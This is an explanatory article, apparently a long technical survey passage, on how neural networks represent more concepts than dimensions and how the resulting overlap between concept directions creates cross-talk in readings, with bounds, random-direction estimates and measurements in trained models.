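# Spurious overlap between concepts when a neural network represents more concepts than it has dimensions

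## What it means to read a concept off a network's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes the text in layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the text (a word or part of a word). The next layer takes these lists as input. The model's designers choose the length of each list, d, which is in the thousands for large models. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside such networks. They want to work out from the activations which properties of the text the network has represented, such as that it is in French, that it mentions a dog, or that the writer is being sarcastic. These properties are called concepts, or "features" in most papers.

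The numbers in an activation come without labels, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore treat an activation of d numbers as a point in a space of d dimensions and look at directions in that space. They usually assume that a network represents a concept by adding a fixed direction to the activation, adding more of it when the concept is more strongly present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. The direction is the concept direction, and the amount added is the concept's strength, which is 0 when the concept is absent. Reading a concept means measuring how far the activation extends along the concept direction, and the resulting number is the reading.

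A network probably represents far too many concepts for each to have a direction at right angles to all the others, so a reading along one concept's direction also picks up unrelated concepts.

### Dot products and overlap

Two dimensions are enough to show how this happens, with one arrow from the origin to (1, 0) and a second from the origin to (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. The dot product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of matching entries, here 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. A vertical line from the tip of the second arrow also meets the horizontal axis at 0.6, so the dot product measures how far the second arrow extends along the first.

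For arrows of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine between two concept directions is called their overlap, and it is defined the same way in 4,096 dimensions as in two.

Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, however they are oriented relative to the axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, with two concepts that lie along the two axes, so that each entry of the activation carries one concept. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each entry respond to both concepts, but the directions are still orthogonal, and rotating back recovers both concepts fully. An entry that responds to many concepts is therefore weak evidence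 that concept directions overlap.

### What a reading contains

Write x for the activation, w₁ to w_N for the directions of the N concepts (each of length 1), and s₁ to s_N for their strengths. Under the linear representation hypothesis the activation is a sum:

$$x = s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + \dots + s_N w_N$$

The simplest way to read concept i is to take the dot product of x with w_i. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the reading is s₁(w_i · w₁) + s₂(w_i · w₂) and so on through all N concepts. One of these terms is concept i's own. A direction of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself, so that term is just s_i. Separating it from the rest gives

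$$w_i \cdot x = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The reading equals the concept's own strength plus, for every other active concept, that concept's strength times its overlap with the one being read. The added part is cross-talk, which most papers call interference. Absent concepts have strength 0, so they add nothing. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) derive the same expression and distinguish positive interference, which raises a reading, from negative interference, which lowers it.

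For example, suppose "is in French" has direction (1, 0), "is a legal contract" has (0.6, 0.8) and "mentions a dog" has (−0.8, 0.6). French overlaps with contract by 0.6 and with dog by −0.8, while contract and dog are orthogonal. A French contract that doesn't mention a dog, with French at strength 2 and contract at strength 1, gives the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The French reading is 2.6, which is the true strength of 2 plus 0.6 of cross-talk from contract. The contract reading is 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, more than double the true strength of 1, because French adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The dog reading is −1.6, although the true strength is 0.

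Suppose an English contract has the contract concept at strength 3 and the other two concepts at 0. The activation is (1.8, 2.4) and the French reading is 1.8. A mildly French text with no other concept active would give the same reading, so someone who sees only that number cannot tell the two texts apart.

The identity is exact only if the sum captures the whole activation. In a real network it probably doesn't, and Shi and colleagues add a residual term for whatever the listed concepts leave out. The readout can also use any vector v instead of the concept's own direction, in which case the relevant overlaps are the dot products of v with the other concepts' directions. Garg and colleagues emphasize this because two concepts with strongly overlapping directions can still be read without error if each has a readout vector orthogonal to the other's direction. They therefore distinguish the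 claim that a network stores a concept as a direction from the claim that a single dot product can recover it, though researchers often conflate the two.

### Why concepts are thought to outnumber dimensions

In two dimensions, two directions can be orthogonal, but a third cannot be orthogonal to both. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually orthogonal. If a layer with d dimensions represents more than d concepts as directions, at least two of those directions must overlap. This is called superposition.

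One reason to think real networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions is the variety of text. Text can be about any person, place, chemical, legal doctrine or programming error, in any language and any tone, and a model that continues all of it competently must distinguish many of these. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that concepts greatly outnumber the few thousand dimensions of a typical activation, though they acknowledge that nobody knows the true number.

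The size of a learned dictionary, which people often cite, is not a direct count of a model's concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on activations from one layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, for activations of perhaps thousands of numbers. The researchers chose these sizes before training, and the model was the same each time. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). That leaves something like 12 million that did, and even those may include several entries for one concept.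 Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same two models, with sizes in powers of two from 512 to 131,072. On their theory, a larger dictionary recovers more of the most common concepts, but its size can't be used to work out how many concepts there are.

Many of the dictionaries' entries have an intelligible meaning (one of the 34 million responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge), and researchers can keep finding more. This makes it plausible that N is much larger than d. It doesn't settle whether anyone has shown superposition directly in a large trained model, which is a harder question.

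### Sparsity

Even one active concept adds cross-talk to the reading of every concept whose direction overlaps with its own, as the English contract did to French. A network can filter out a single small term of this kind, but the terms can add up when several concepts are active together. Their number stays low because most concepts are absent from most text. Peng and colleagues use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which concerns tennis, two particular players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. A fuller list might include dozens of concepts, but it would leave out nearly everything a language model can represent. This property, called sparsity, means that the number of concepts active at once, written k, is tiny compared with N. The sum in the identity above runs over N − 1 other concepts, but only the active ones contribute.

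An example with five concepts in two dimensions shows why sparsity helps. If their directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart, each overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31 and with the two farther ones by −0.81. When one concept is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its neighbours read 0.31 and the others −0.81, so a rule that ignores every reading below one half identifies the active concept. When two concepts that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the absent concept between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the same rule misses both active concepts and reports the absent one.

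The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five concepts is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once in about 8% of cases. If each is active 1% of the time, this falls to about 0.1%.

In a large model, unlike in this picture, many concepts are always active at once. In all three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, an average of fewer than 300 entries were active per token. This suggests a k far above 1, although the figure is partly a product of the method, because training penalises activity. Practically every reading therefore includes cross-talk. Superposition remains workable if the individual overlaps are small enough that a few hundred terms, some positive and some negative, add up to less than the strengths that matter.

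### The toy models of 2022

The idea took its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a report by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial concepts into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, using a final step that sets negative outputs to zero. With five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, or how often each concept was absent. When all the concepts were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers acknowledged precursors in earlier speculation prompted by neurons that respond to unrelated things, the mathematics of compressed sensing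 (recovering a sparse signal from few measurements), and theories of how groups of brain cells share a code. Their contribution was a clean demonstration in networks whose concepts they had chosen. They thought that superposition would probably carry over to larger models but were much less sure about the geometry.

### How far the linear picture holds

Everything above assumes that concepts are directions, and the evidence for that is uneven. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the modern use of "linear representation hypothesis" to the 2022 report and count 612 papers containing the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They distinguish the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all concepts as directions, from the weak version, that they represent some this way. One counterexample to the strong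 version is that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. No counterexample can refute the weak version, although each new success supports it.

An experiment described in the survey shows how much a reading depends on choosing the right concept. Researchers fitted linear probes to the activations of a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe is a vector whose dot product with the activation should give a chosen property. Probes for black against white stones were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The activations held the information along a direction, but the researchers had first probed for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, definition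 of the concept and set of test inputs, and the same is true of a reading.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

Two concepts' directions can overlap merely because the network has too few dimensions to keep all its concepts orthogonal. "Is in French" and "mentions a dog" have no special connection, but their directions may end up at 88 degrees instead of 90. This spurious overlap produces cross-talk, which adds noise when we read either concept.

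Overlap can also reflect a real relationship between concepts. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay near "December". When two words tend to appear together, the cross-talk between them helps the network reconstruct the record, so treating it as noise would discard information. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), concepts that hardly ever occur together can also share dimensions. A network can give such a pair opposite directions without much error, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues did, and the resulting overlap is neither random nor a sign of similar meaning.

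Machine learning has a much older use of "spurious", in "spurious correlation", that has nothing to do with geometry. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal and arises by chance or through some third variable. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, applies the term to an association between a label and an attribute that does not really predict it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) deliberately creates such an association by adding coughs only to speech recordings labeled "happy". The classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, presumably because it had learned to detect coughs.

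Adding dimensions would not fix that classifier, because the problem is in its training data. Even if "cough" and "happy" had orthogonal directions, a probe trained on those recordings would still respond to coughing. Perfect training data would not remove the overlap between French and dogs, which is caused by a shortage of dimensions. A linear probe that gives high readings on the wrong inputs may have either problem or both, and they need different fixes.

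### A case with realistic numbers

Suppose that a layer has d = 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary width for a language model, and represents N = 300,000 concepts. Nobody can count the concepts, so N is an assumption, but it is small compared with the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues. The layer then has about 73 concepts per dimension, and at most 4,096 of the 300,000 concept directions can be mutually orthogonal. If 100 concepts are active in some activation, the reading for any absent concept is just the sum of 100 cross-talk terms. The size of that sum depends on how large the overlaps must be among the roughly 45 billion pairs of directions.

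## Calculating how much overlap a given number of dimensions forces

No arrangement of 300,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions can make every overlap zero. Linear algebra sets a minimum for the average squared overlap, and directions chosen at random come within about 1% of it. Random directions are therefore a useful reference case, especially since their overlaps are easy to calculate in detail.

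### The floor on total overlap

Let G be the matrix with one row and one column for each of the N concepts, where the entry in row i and column j is w_i · w_j. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a direction with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal adds up to N. Every other entry is the overlap between two different concepts.

G has 90 billion entries in the example, but they cannot vary freely because each is the dot product of two vectors of only d numbers. G therefore has rank at most d, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d or fewer rows. A symmetric matrix like G stretches space by fixed factors, called eigenvalues, along a set of perpendicular axes. Because G has rank at most d, at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of G's diagonal entries, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries.

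So at most d eigenvalues share a total of N. The squares of d numbers with a fixed total have the smallest possible sum when the numbers are equal. Here each would be N/d, and the squares would add up to N²/d. The squared entries of G therefore add up to at least N²/d. The diagonal supplies N of this, and overlaps must supply the rest:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{N^2}{d} - N \;=\; \frac{N(N-d)}{d}$$

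The five concepts spaced evenly around a circle meet the bound exactly. With N = 5 and d = 2, the squared overlaps must total at least 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5. Each concept has an overlap of 0.31 with two others and −0.81 with the other two, so its squared overlaps add up to 1.5, and the total for all five concepts is 7.5.

The sum has N(N − 1) terms, because it counts each pair twice. Dividing by that number gives the smallest possible average squared overlap, and the largest overlap must be at least the square root of this average:

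$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound, which Welch published in 1974. For 300,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, it is the square root of 295,904 / (4,096 × 299,999), or 0.0155, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. The worst pair can overlap by more than the bound, as with the five concepts on the circle, where the bound is 0.61 and the worst pair overlaps by 0.81. The average overlap (strictly, the root mean square) equals the bound for any arrangement whose nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, which mathematicians call a tight frame.

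Once N is many times d, adding concepts barely raises the floor. In 4,096 dimensions, the floor is 0.0120 for 10,000 concepts and 0.0155 for 300,000, and it never exceeds 0.0156 however many concepts are added. Not knowing the true N therefore matters little here.

A network can spread the total unevenly. Shi and colleagues describe a measure called feature capacity. For a concept whose direction has length 1, it is 1 divided by the sum of the concept's squared overlaps with all concepts, including itself. A concept orthogonal to all the others has capacity 1, and each concept on the circle has capacity 2/5. The capacities in a layer add up to at most d, so the average in the example is at most about 1/73 of a dimension per concept. If 1,000 important concepts each had a dimension to themselves, the other 299,000 would have to share 3,096 dimensions, and their floor would rise from 0.0155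 to 0.0179.

### Random directions

Now suppose that each direction is equally likely to point anywhere, independently of the others. To find the typical overlap of two such directions, rotate the space so that the first one lies along the first axis. The overlap is then simply the first entry of the second direction. That direction has length 1, so its d squared entries add up to 1. No entry differs from the others in any systematic way, so each squared entry averages 1/d. The overlap itself averages zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely, and its typical size is

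$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4{,}096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.0156$$

The floor was 0.0155, so random placement produces barely more overlap on average than the floor requires. This is because N is 73 times d. With only slightly more concepts than dimensions, a careful arrangement could keep nearly all of them orthogonal and would produce much less overlap than a random one.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full distribution. An overlap of size ρ has a probability density proportional to

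$$(1 - \rho^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every overlap from −1 to 1 is equally likely. As d grows, the density narrows around zero and approaches a normal (bell-shaped) curve. In 4,096 dimensions, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.0156, is accurate enough for most purposes. About two thirds of overlaps are within 0.0156 of zero, and 95% are within about 0.031.

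### Nearest neighbours and the worst pair

The remaining overlaps are rare, but each concept has 299,999 others to overlap with. An overlap of 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero, and a normal variable is that far from its mean, in either direction, about 0.14% of the time. Each concept therefore overlaps about 410 others by more than 0.05, and about 19 by more than 0.0625.

A concept's nearest neighbour is the one with the largest overlap in size, whether positive or negative. To estimate that overlap, look for the size that a random pair exceeds about once in 300,000 tries. A rough formula, using the natural logarithm, is

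$$\text{nearest neighbour} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

which gives 0.078. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and a more careful calculation puts the typical value at 0.074, an angle of about 86 degrees.

For the worst pair in the whole layer, the number of tries is the number of pairs, about N²/2, or 45 billion. Squaring N doubles its logarithm, so the rough formula becomes

$$\text{worst pair} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{d}}$$

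or 0.111. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, prove that this formula becomes exact as N and d grow, so long as ln N grows more slowly than d. They also work out how the worst overlap varies from one random arrangement to another. Applied to the example, their result gives a median of 0.105, with nine arrangements in ten falling between 0.101 and 0.111.

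The overlaps are not fully independent, and the proof has to account for this. If concept A lies very close to both B and C, then B and C cannot be far apart. Cai and Jiang show that any two overlaps are still independent of each other, even when they share a concept. This pairwise independence is enough to treat the number of extreme pairs like a count of rare, independent events.

The worst pair's overlap is nearly seven times the floor of 0.0155, so careful placement could reduce it a great deal. The ideal arrangement would be an equiangular tight frame, a set of directions in which every pair overlaps by the same amount. Such a set can contain at most about d²/2 directions, or 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. 300,000 is well within that limit, although these frames exist only for some combinations of N and d. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the directions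 in its trained networks came much closer to such a frame than their random starting positions did, though they did not form a perfect one. A real network may therefore avoid the extreme overlaps that random placement would produce, but it cannot avoid the average overlap.

### The same effect in statistics

Statisticians encountered these numbers earlier, in work unrelated to neural networks. If a researcher measures many unrelated variables, such as the activity of thousands of genes, in a small number of people, some pairs of variables will rise and fall together by chance. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, call this spurious correlation and compare it to finding two people in a big city who look alike but are not related.

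Correlations between variables correspond exactly to overlaps between concept directions. A variable measured on 60 people is a list of 60 numbers, so it is a point in 60-dimensional space. If we subtract each variable's average from its numbers and rescale its list to length 1, the correlation between two variables is the dot product of their lists. The observations are the dimensions, and the variables are the concepts. Subtracting the average removes one dimension, so 60 observations give 59 dimensions. Searching thousands of variables for the best match to one of them is the same calculation as finding a concept's nearest neighbour.

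Fan, Han and Liu ran 1,000 simulations with 60 observations of either 800 or 6,400 independent variables, and recorded the highest correlation between the first variable and any other. It was higher with 6,400 variables. The formula for random directions gives typical values of about 0.42 and 0.48, although every true correlation was zero. The researchers then correlated the first variable with combinations of four others. With 6,400 variables, the best combination matched the first variable so closely that they considered the two practically indistinguishable.

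Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, define the maximum spurious correlation as the highest correlation that a search can reach when the variables are unrelated. In one example, a standard method selected 25 of 47,292 gene measurements on 90 people to predict the activity of another gene, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured values. They argue that this figure means little until it is compared with the highest correlation that 25 selected measurements could reach on unrelated data. The best single measurement out of 47,292 independent ones, all unrelated to the target gene, would typically reach about 0.44.

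If a researcher searches 300,000 concepts for the one closest to "is in French" and finds an overlap of 0.07, the result is what chance would produce. If the researcher had chosen both concepts before looking, chance would produce an overlap that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

Unlike a spurious correlation in statistics, which shrinks toward its true value of zero as observations accumulate, the overlap in a network is a real property of the trained weights. Collecting more text helps a researcher measure the overlap but does not reduce it.

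### Why so many directions fit

Because the worst overlap depends on the logarithm of N, a space has room for a very large number of nearly orthogonal directions. The classic result behind this is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which shows that any N points can be mapped into a space whose number of dimensions grows only with ln N, while the distances between them stay almost the same. Applying the lemma to N mutually orthogonal vectors and the origin gives N nearly orthogonal directions in the smaller space.

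A short argument gives concrete numbers. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most

$$2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs beyond ε is less than N² times the exponential. If this comes to 1 or less, at least one arrangement must have no such pair. The condition holds whenever

$$N \leq e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

In 4,096 dimensions this guarantees room for about 28,000 directions with no overlap above 0.1, about 10 billion with none above 0.15, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with none above 0.2. The exponent is proportional to d, so doubling the dimensions squares the count. In 8,192 dimensions, about 780 million directions fit with no overlap above 0.1.

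These figures are for pairs of concepts, but an activation is a sum of many directions, so small overlaps can add up. Roughly 410 concepts overlap a given one by more than 0.05 in absolute value, and about half of those overlaps are positive. If 100 of the concepts with positive overlaps were active together at strength 1, the readout for the given concept would be more than 5 even though that concept was absent.

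Shi and colleagues give a simpler case in which no readout of any kind can succeed. Three directions in a plane are as far apart as possible when they are at 120 degrees to each other, and equal-length arrows along them add up to zero. If all three concepts are active at equal strength, the activation is therefore the same as when none is active.

Pairwise overlaps alone can guarantee readable sums, but the guarantee is weak. Cai and Jiang cite a result that suitable algorithms can recover any combination of k active concepts exactly if the worst overlap multiplied by 2k − 1 is less than 1. With a worst overlap of 0.105, this covers combinations of at most 5 concepts. Even if every pair in the layer met the floor of 0.0155, it would cover only 32. Larger combinations may still be recoverable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. How many dimensions a layer needs for accurate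 readings depends on the method of reading, and on whether the method has to work for every combination or only for most.

### From overlaps to cross-talk

If the active concepts are unrelated to a given concept, their overlaps with it very rarely add up to a large total. About 205 concepts overlap the given concept by more than +0.05, and a random set of 100 active concepts would contain, on average, 0.07 of them.

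Take an absent concept, and suppose that k unrelated concepts are active at strength 1. The reading is the sum of k overlaps. For random directions, these are independent, average zero and have a variance of 1/d each. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum has a variance of k/d and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

With k = 100 and d = 4,096, this is 10/64, or about 0.156. The 100 overlaps would add up to about 1.25 if they all had the same sign, but positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The reading for an absent concept is therefore usually within 0.16 of zero, and it is more than 0.31 from zero about 5% of the time. The reading for a concept present at strength 1 varies around 1 by nearly the same amount, because of cross-talk from the other k − 1 active concepts.

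If the strengths differ, each concept contributes in proportion to the square of its strength. The standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2}{d}}$$

One concept at strength 10 therefore adds as much noise as 100 concepts at strength 1. When the concepts' directions are nearly orthogonal, the square root of the summed squared strengths is roughly the length of the activation. A researcher can estimate the cross-talk by dividing that length by √d, without identifying any of the concepts. The estimate will be too high if a large component of the activation is the same for every input.

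Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, supports this estimate with a proof and a simulation. The proof covers random directions and any strengths between −1 and 1 that do not depend on the directions. It shows that cross-talk exceeds a size ε with probability at most

$$2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/(2k)}$$

which is the standard bound for a normal variable with variance k/d. The simulation ran 40,000 trials for each combination of settings, with 2 to 24 active concepts, 512 to 4,096 concepts in total and 64 to 512 dimensions. Where failures were rare, the normal approximation predicted their rate closely. These layers are much smaller than those of a large language model, but the approximation should improve with more dimensions and more active concepts.

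Nearly all of this noise comes from the many tiny overlaps. The 410 or so concepts with overlaps beyond 0.05 account for only about 1.7% of a concept's total squared overlap. In a typical activation with 100 active concepts, there is about a one-in-eight chance that at least one of them is active. Checking that a concept's closest neighbours are inactive therefore rules out very little of the usual noise. These neighbours can still cause occasional large errors, especially if one of them is strongly active.

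The minimum total overlap also limits how much a network can reduce the noise by arranging its directions well. If every set of k concepts is equally likely to be active, the average squared cross-talk is very nearly k times the average squared overlap. With 100 active concepts, the best possible arrangement gives cross-talk with a standard deviation of 0.155 when averaged over all concepts, compared with 0.156 for random directions. To do better with the same readout, a network must make use of some combinations of concepts occurring more often than others.

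The table gives the same quantities for three layer widths. The nearest-neighbour and worst-pair rows show medians for random directions. The cross-talk rows are for unrelated concepts active at strength 1.

| Quantity | d = 768 | d = 4,096 | d = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch bound, N = 300,000 | 0.0360 | 0.0155 | 0.0088 |
| Typical overlap of random directions, any N | 0.0361 | 0.0156 | 0.0090 |
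| Nearest neighbour, N = 30,000 | 0.152 | 0.066 | 0.038 |
| Nearest neighbour, N = 300,000 | 0.169 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| Nearest neighbour, N = 30 million | 0.200 | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Worst pair, N = 30,000 | 0.216 | 0.094 | 0.054 |
| Worst pair, N = 300,000 | 0.240 | 0.105 | 0.061 |
| Worst pair, N = 30 million | 0.282 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Cross-talk, k = 10 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| Cross-talk, k = 100 | 0.361 | 0.156 | 0.090 |
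| Cross-talk, k = 300 | 0.625 | 0.271 | 0.156 |

Overlap grows slowly with the number of concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, going from 300,000 concepts to 30 million raises the typical overlap between a concept and its nearest neighbour by 18%, from 0.074 to 0.087. The number of dimensions matters far more. For example, 30 million concepts in 12,288 dimensions overlap less than 30,000 do in 4,096.

In this estimate, cross-talk doesn't depend on N, but it grows with the square root of k, so a hundredfold increase in the number of active concepts makes it ten times larger. In a layer with 768 dimensions and 300 active concepts, the standard deviation of the cross-talk is 0.625, so a concept at strength 1 would often be hard to tell from an absent one. In 12,288 dimensions, the same 300 concepts produce as much cross-talk as 100 active concepts do in 4,096.

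Errors in estimating k matter more than errors in estimating N. An estimate of N that is wrong by a factor of 100 hardly changes the predicted nearest-neighbour overlap, but if an estimate of k is too low by a factor of 4, the true cross-talk is twice the prediction. Estimates of k taken from learned dictionaries could easily be too low.

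## Measuring overlap in a trained network

The figures so far are for random directions. To compare a trained network with them, a researcher has to take vectors from the network, summarise their overlaps in one number, and check that number against the value for random directions with the same N and d.

### Choosing the vectors and the statistic

The easiest vectors to obtain are the output token vectors. A language model ends with a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final activation. These rows are part of the model's weights, so a researcher knows their exact values and how many there are. However, they belong only to the last layer, and a token such as "ing" is hardly a concept.

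A sparse autoencoder can be trained on any layer, and the directions in its dictionary correspond more closely to concepts, but the researcher chooses how many there are. Linear probes are trained to detect concepts that the researcher named in advance. However, a probe is a readout vector and may not align with the concept's own direction, so the overlap between two probes can differ from the overlap between the two concept directions.

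The next step is to divide every vector by its length, because otherwise the dot products depend on the vectors' lengths as well as the angles between them. Some researchers also subtract the average of all the vectors. This removes any component that every vector shares, which would otherwise raise every overlap, so a reported overlap is hard to interpret without knowing whether the average was subtracted.

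The result also depends on the statistic. The mean squared overlap determines the typical amount of cross-talk. The mean largest overlap is the absolute overlap between each vector and its nearest neighbour, averaged over vectors. A researcher can also count the pairs whose overlap exceeds a cut-off. These statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer. Suppose a layer has 150,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and uses each for two concepts, so each of the 300,000 concepts has an exact twin. The mean largest overlap is then 1, the maximum, but the mean squared overlap is only about 1.4% higher than for 300,000 independent random directions.

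| Statistic | 300,000 random directions | 150,000 random directions, each used twice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared overlap | 0.000244 | 0.000247 |
| Mean largest overlap | 0.074 | 1 |
| Share of pairs above 0.05 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Number of pairs above 0.2 | 0 | 150,000 |

No readout can separate a concept from its twin, but the twins raise the mean squared overlap by only 1.4%, because each concept's squared overlaps with the others already add up to 73 and its twin adds 1.

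The mean squared overlap can be computed without comparing every pair of vectors, which would take 45 billion dot products for 300,000 vectors. If W is the matrix with the concept directions as columns, the squared entries of WWᵀ have the same sum as the squared entries of G, but WWᵀ has only d rows and d columns. Adding up its 16.8 million squared entries, subtracting N for the diagonal of G, and dividing by N(N − 1) gives the mean squared overlap. The mean largest overlap requires the full comparison, but comparing a sample of a few thousand vectors with all the others gives a good estimate.

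Unlike the mean squared overlap, the mean largest overlap can reveal a careful arrangement of concept directions. An equiangular frame would lower the mean largest overlap from 0.074 to 0.0155, but it would lower the mean squared overlap by only about 1%.

SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial benchmark for testing sparse autoencoders, has about 16,000 known concept directions in 768 dimensions. Each direction's largest overlap with another averages 0.14, slightly less than the 0.15 or so expected from random directions. The average would be 0.083 for ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions. The benchmark is therefore more crowded than a large model could plausibly be, if the model uses all its dimensions equally, which is doubtful.

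### Output token vectors and scaling laws

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore measured the overlaps between output token vectors in four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). The mean squared overlap across all pairs of normalised vectors fell roughly as 1/d as the model width d grew, though the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line. Every token vector had a non-zero length, and the vocabularies were many times larger than the widths. The researchers concluded that all four families are in strong superposition, their term for a network that represents all its concepts along overlapping directions instead of keeping only the most frequent ones.

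They proposed this as an explanation of neural scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss (its average prediction error) as the model grows. In toy networks similar to those of Elhage and colleagues, they controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights. Under weak superposition, the loss came from concepts the network did not represent, so how it fell with the width d depended on how common those concepts were. Under strong superposition, the loss came from the overlaps and fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of concept frequencies.

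To extend this to language models, they considered a final activation that points exactly along one token's vector. When the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on width is approximately proportional to the squared overlaps, so it should also fall as 1/d. They then fitted the losses of all the models on four text collections with the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + \text{constant}$$

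where the constant differs for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

The formula has 18 adjustable parameters, 16 of which are constants. In these families the wider models are also deeper, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the loss depends on depth, and their argument holds only if width and depth contribute similar amounts to it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) later generalised their theory. Shi and colleagues consider the connection between overlap and scaling laws empirically supported but its mechanism not yet established.

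### What the 1/d law can show

Random vectors in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/d on average, so a value near 1/d in a trained network is not evidence that training arranged the vectors. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 token vectors in 768 dimensions. Its random value is 0.00130 and the lowest possible value is 0.00128, so training could bring the mean squared overlap at most about 1.5% below the random value.

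The measurement rules out some arrangements with much more overlap than random vectors have. If all the token vectors shared a component of length 0.3 and were otherwise random, their overlaps would average 0.09, and the mean squared overlap would stay above 0.008 at any width. At 4,096 dimensions that is 33 times the random value. A decline of roughly 1/d means the vectors have no large shared component.

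A statistic can show that training improved on chance only if random vectors do not already nearly minimise it. The MIT researchers used the variance of the absolute overlaps, which is zero in an equiangular frame, to show that the vectors in their toy networks were closer to such a frame than random vectors are. They report no such comparison for the language models.

### Dictionaries compared with random directions

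Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, make the same objection to any claim that a network is efficient because its cross-talk is close to the Welch floor. They then look for differences from random that remain. Their measure uses the best linear readout for each concept instead of the concept's own direction. This is the vector g that reads 1 when concept i is present at strength 1 and keeps the sum of its squared overlaps with all the other concepts as small as possible. The solution is

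$$g_i = \frac{(WW^\top)^{-1} w_i}{h_i}, \qquad h_i = w_i^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} w_i$$

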